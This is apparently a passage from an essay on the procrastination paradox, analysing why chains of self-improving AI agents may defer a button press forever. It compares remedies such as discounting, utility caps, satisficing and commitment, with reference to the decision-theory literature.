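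An agent that doesn't know the risk runs into a similar difficulty. Suppose it first treats every value of s between 0 and 1 as equally likely. By Laplace's rule, after t steps without a breakdown, the probability of surviving the next step is (t + 1)/(t + 2). This is 1/2 at the start, 10/11 after nine steps and 100/101 after 99. The agents still agree about when to act, because each later agent updates only on the steps the button has already survived. But their discount weakens over time. If each successor is 1 per cent better, waiting one more step has the higher expected value from step 100 onwards. A fragile button would probably have broken by then, so the agents who reach that point mostly have durable buttons.

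A proof-based agent's theory has to describe the risk as part of the world. If the theory sets s to 0.9, waiting can't be worth more than 0.9, whatever the successors do. Comparing this bound with the value of pressing now refutes the claim that waiting is as good, so the theory again only has to be consistent to avoid proving that claim.

None of this helps if the improvement outweighs the risk, as it did in triple or nothing. With a 20 per cent risk and a 50 per cent improvement at each step, the agents keep waiting and are certain to lose the button eventually.

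### Other ways to stop the waiting

Several other remedies don't make the goal depend on timing. The table shows how they work in two cases. The first is the undiscounted button with equal successors. The second is the earlier case with γ = 0.8, g = 1.5 and a starting quality of 1, where discounting alone leaves the agents waiting forever.

| Remedy | Undiscounted button, equal successors | γ = 0.8, g = 1.5 | Cost |
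|---|---|---|---|
| Last possible action at step 100 | Somebody acts by step 100 | Agent 100 acts | Limits the number of handovers |
| Break ties by acting | Agent 0 acts | Nobody acts | Fails if waiting earns any bonus |
| Cap utility at 1,000 | No help | Agent 17 acts | Ignores quality above 1,000 |
| Act once quality is good enough | Agent 0 acts if 1 is enough | Agent 6 acts if 10 is enough | Rejects known improvements |
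| Commit to acting at step 100 | Agent 100 acts | Agent 100 acts | Cannot respond to news |
| Assume all successors will choose alike | Agent 0 acts | Agent 0 acts | Gives up all improvement |

A commenter on Taylor's post compared the paradox to a recursion with no base case, and argued that the solution is a well-founded order of successors, in which every chain of handovers must end. A finite universe might provide such an order, or the first agent might build one in. For example, each agent could carry a counter that its successor has to lower.

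The first agent doesn't have to fix the number of handovers itself. It could hold a rank above every finite number and let its successor choose any finite number as the counter's starting value. The chain still ends, because the counter must fall from then on. But in the second test case, this only passes the problem of choosing a stopping step to the successor. A deadline also forbids useful rewrites once the counter reaches zero, and the agent that started with T_7 had the same problem.

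If the agents face a real deadline but don't know when it is, the discount factor γ is again a survival probability. It is constant if each step has the same chance of being the last.

Breaking ties by acting is close to using a discount factor just below 1. The agent cares first about whether somebody presses the button and only then about when, so it never gives up any chance of success for speed. This remedy changes the goal least, but even a small bonus for waiting defeats it, because there is no tie to break when γg is above 1.

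Capping utility doesn't help with the original button, where nothing is worth more than 1 anyway. In the second case, quality reaches 985 at step 17 and would pass the cap at the next step. Valued from the start, acting at step 17 is worth 22 and acting at step 18 is worth only 18, so agent 17 acts.

The drawback of a cap is that the agent doesn't prefer a result a million times as good as the first agent's to one a thousand times as good. Arntzenius and colleagues think some coherent preferences don't allow any such cap. They imagine a Methuselah for whom even a tiny chance of a longer life is worth having if the life is long enough. If his utility were bounded, some chances would be so small that no length of life could make up for them.

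Herbert Simon introduced "satisficing", or settling for a satisfactory result, for people who can't list and compare all their options. The waiting agents would have to choose a good-enough option while knowing of a better one, which is harder to defend. *Can God Satisfice?* (Kraay 2013) examines whether a perfect being could do this if every possible world could be improved on, and finds that philosophers dispute it even for human beings. Roy Sorensen objected in 2006 that the owner of EverBetter Wine may not settle for any particular day to drink it. Kraay quotes him as writing that "reason declares there is no permissible alternative".

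Taken literally, this rules out every choice, including never drinking the wine, so it can't guide the owner. Bruce Langtry, whom Kraay also discusses, argues that a correct theory should recommend choosing some good option in such a case, so it shouldn't recommend against each of them. Michael Slote reaches a similar view by imagining a fountain of youth that gives more life the closer one stands to it. There is no closest position, but he thinks one can choose a distance without being irrational, even if the choice isn't ideally rational.

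In *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, Tucker answers Sorensen without defending satisficing. An agent can aim for as much good as possible and still choose some arbitrarily high amount, because the lack of a best option is a reason to stop looking for one. Tucker contrasts this with true satisficing, in which the agent wants a certain amount for its own sake and doesn't aim for more. He thinks true satisficing is poorly defended, while the kind of choice he describes is widely accepted.

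Tucker's distinction matters more when the agents have to choose again at every step. His agent could pick step 100 as a reasonable stopping point, but its successor at step 100 has the same aim and still has no best option, so it could pick step 200 for the same reason. Tucker's agent therefore needs a way to commit its successors to its choice. A true satisficer doesn't need one, because it stops when its quality reaches 10 and has no wish to continue, but it is harder to justify than Tucker's agent.

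Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a case very close to the undiscounted button. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues think Fred was irrational not to form an intention at the start if doing so could have made success more likely. If it couldn't, they think none of his decisions was irrational. An agent at the button is better placed because one press is enough, so it could succeed alone if it stopped relying on the others.

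They defend standard decision theory on the ground that a rule isn't at fault if it ruins only agents that can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and that we should reject it. Applying it to the button would be lenient, because the procrastinating agents' belief that the button would be pressed was false, even though they too could have escaped by binding themselves.

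Committing to act at a fixed step loses value when circumstances change. Suppose the first agent commits its line to acting at step 100, and at step 40 the improvement stops. With γ = 0.8, waiting another 60 steps leaves less than two-millionths of the value of acting at step 40. Committing to act by step 100 would avoid this loss, but the agents before the deadline would again have to judge for themselves whether to act, which is what made them unreliable.

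Arntzenius and colleagues also consider a version of Eve's problem with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece of apple. An adviser who thinks the others reason the same way could treat refusing a piece as evidence that the others will refuse too. Evidential decision theory counts this as a reason to refuse, because it evaluates an action by what it indicates. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reason because, as causal decision theorists, they count only what an action brings about.

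This reasoning works for the button without any discount, because if all the agents will choose alike, waiting means that nobody ever presses, and pressing is worth 1. In the second case, the first agent also acts, but it gets a value of 1 when a short wait would have been worth more. An agent could instead consider rules that depend on the step number, such as "act at step 100", but then there is no best rule. The assumption that all the agents will choose alike is also less plausible when each successor is a modified program that may reason differently.

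### Does an infinite problem need a solution?

One commenter on Taylor's post found it hard to take the paradox seriously. The commenter reasoned that many ways of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and that infinite situations seem very unlikely, so it seemed unreasonable to demand the right answer. The blog post *Paradoxes and infinity* similarly questions whether the puzzles of Arntzenius and colleagues should have practical implications.

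The philosopher Vann McGee's argument against unbounded utility shows why one might be suspicious. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers a series of bets:

- The first wins $3 if tails first comes up on toss 1, and loses $1 if it never comes up.
- The second loses $4 if tails first comes up on toss 1, and wins $9 if it does so on toss 2.
- The third loses $10 on toss 2 and wins $21 on toss 3, and the later bets continue the pattern.

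The first three bets have expected gains of $1.50, $0.25 and $0.125, and all the later ones are favourable too. But anyone who takes them all is certain to lose $1, because each win comes with a loss $1 larger on the next bet. Someone who takes only a finite number of bets might avoid this loss, since tails might first come up on the toss that wins the last one. The essay *Trust in Bayes* expresses scepticism about paradoxes that rely on infinite sets of bets.

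The button has the same structure, since waiting leads to disaster only when there is no last agent. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes such cases as sequences of choices where the outcome in the limit is much worse than the value the sequence approaches. It points out that the agents' preferences have no obvious defect, yet someone could exploit the agents as if their preferences were circular. A sceptic can reply that real agents face only finite sequences.

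The procrastination paradox has a real-life example that doesn't involve infinity. Tenenbaum and Raffman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, consider someone who wants to write a good book. No single moment of work decides whether the book gets written, so the writer would often rather do something else. A writer who gave in every time would never finish, even though at each moment they would rather work than not write the book at all. Discounting makes this problem worse because it lowers the value of the future book relative to the effort required now.

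But the writer isn't making the mistake that interested Taylor. In her reply, she explained that researchers want AI systems to build successors they can trust to make good decisions, and that a method for an endless line of systems to trust one another would be very useful. She was using the infinite line to test the systems' reasoning. The paradox shows that such a method can be unsound, because the systems prove that somebody will press the button when nobody ever does.

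The reasoning can be wrong at a finite step. An agent with one of Visser's unsound theories wrongly concludes at step 0 that ZF contains a contradiction. If it had to choose between a small reward now and a large reward when a computer search finds the contradiction, it could prove that the large reward would come, choose it, and never receive it.

Discounting can prevent the agent from choosing to defer if it needs to know when the reward will come, but the false theorem remains. Discounting also makes the button a poor test of trust when successors are no better than the agent, because the agent passes by pressing the button without relying on a successor. A better test would give the agent a successor worth waiting for, so that it has to rely on what the successor proves.
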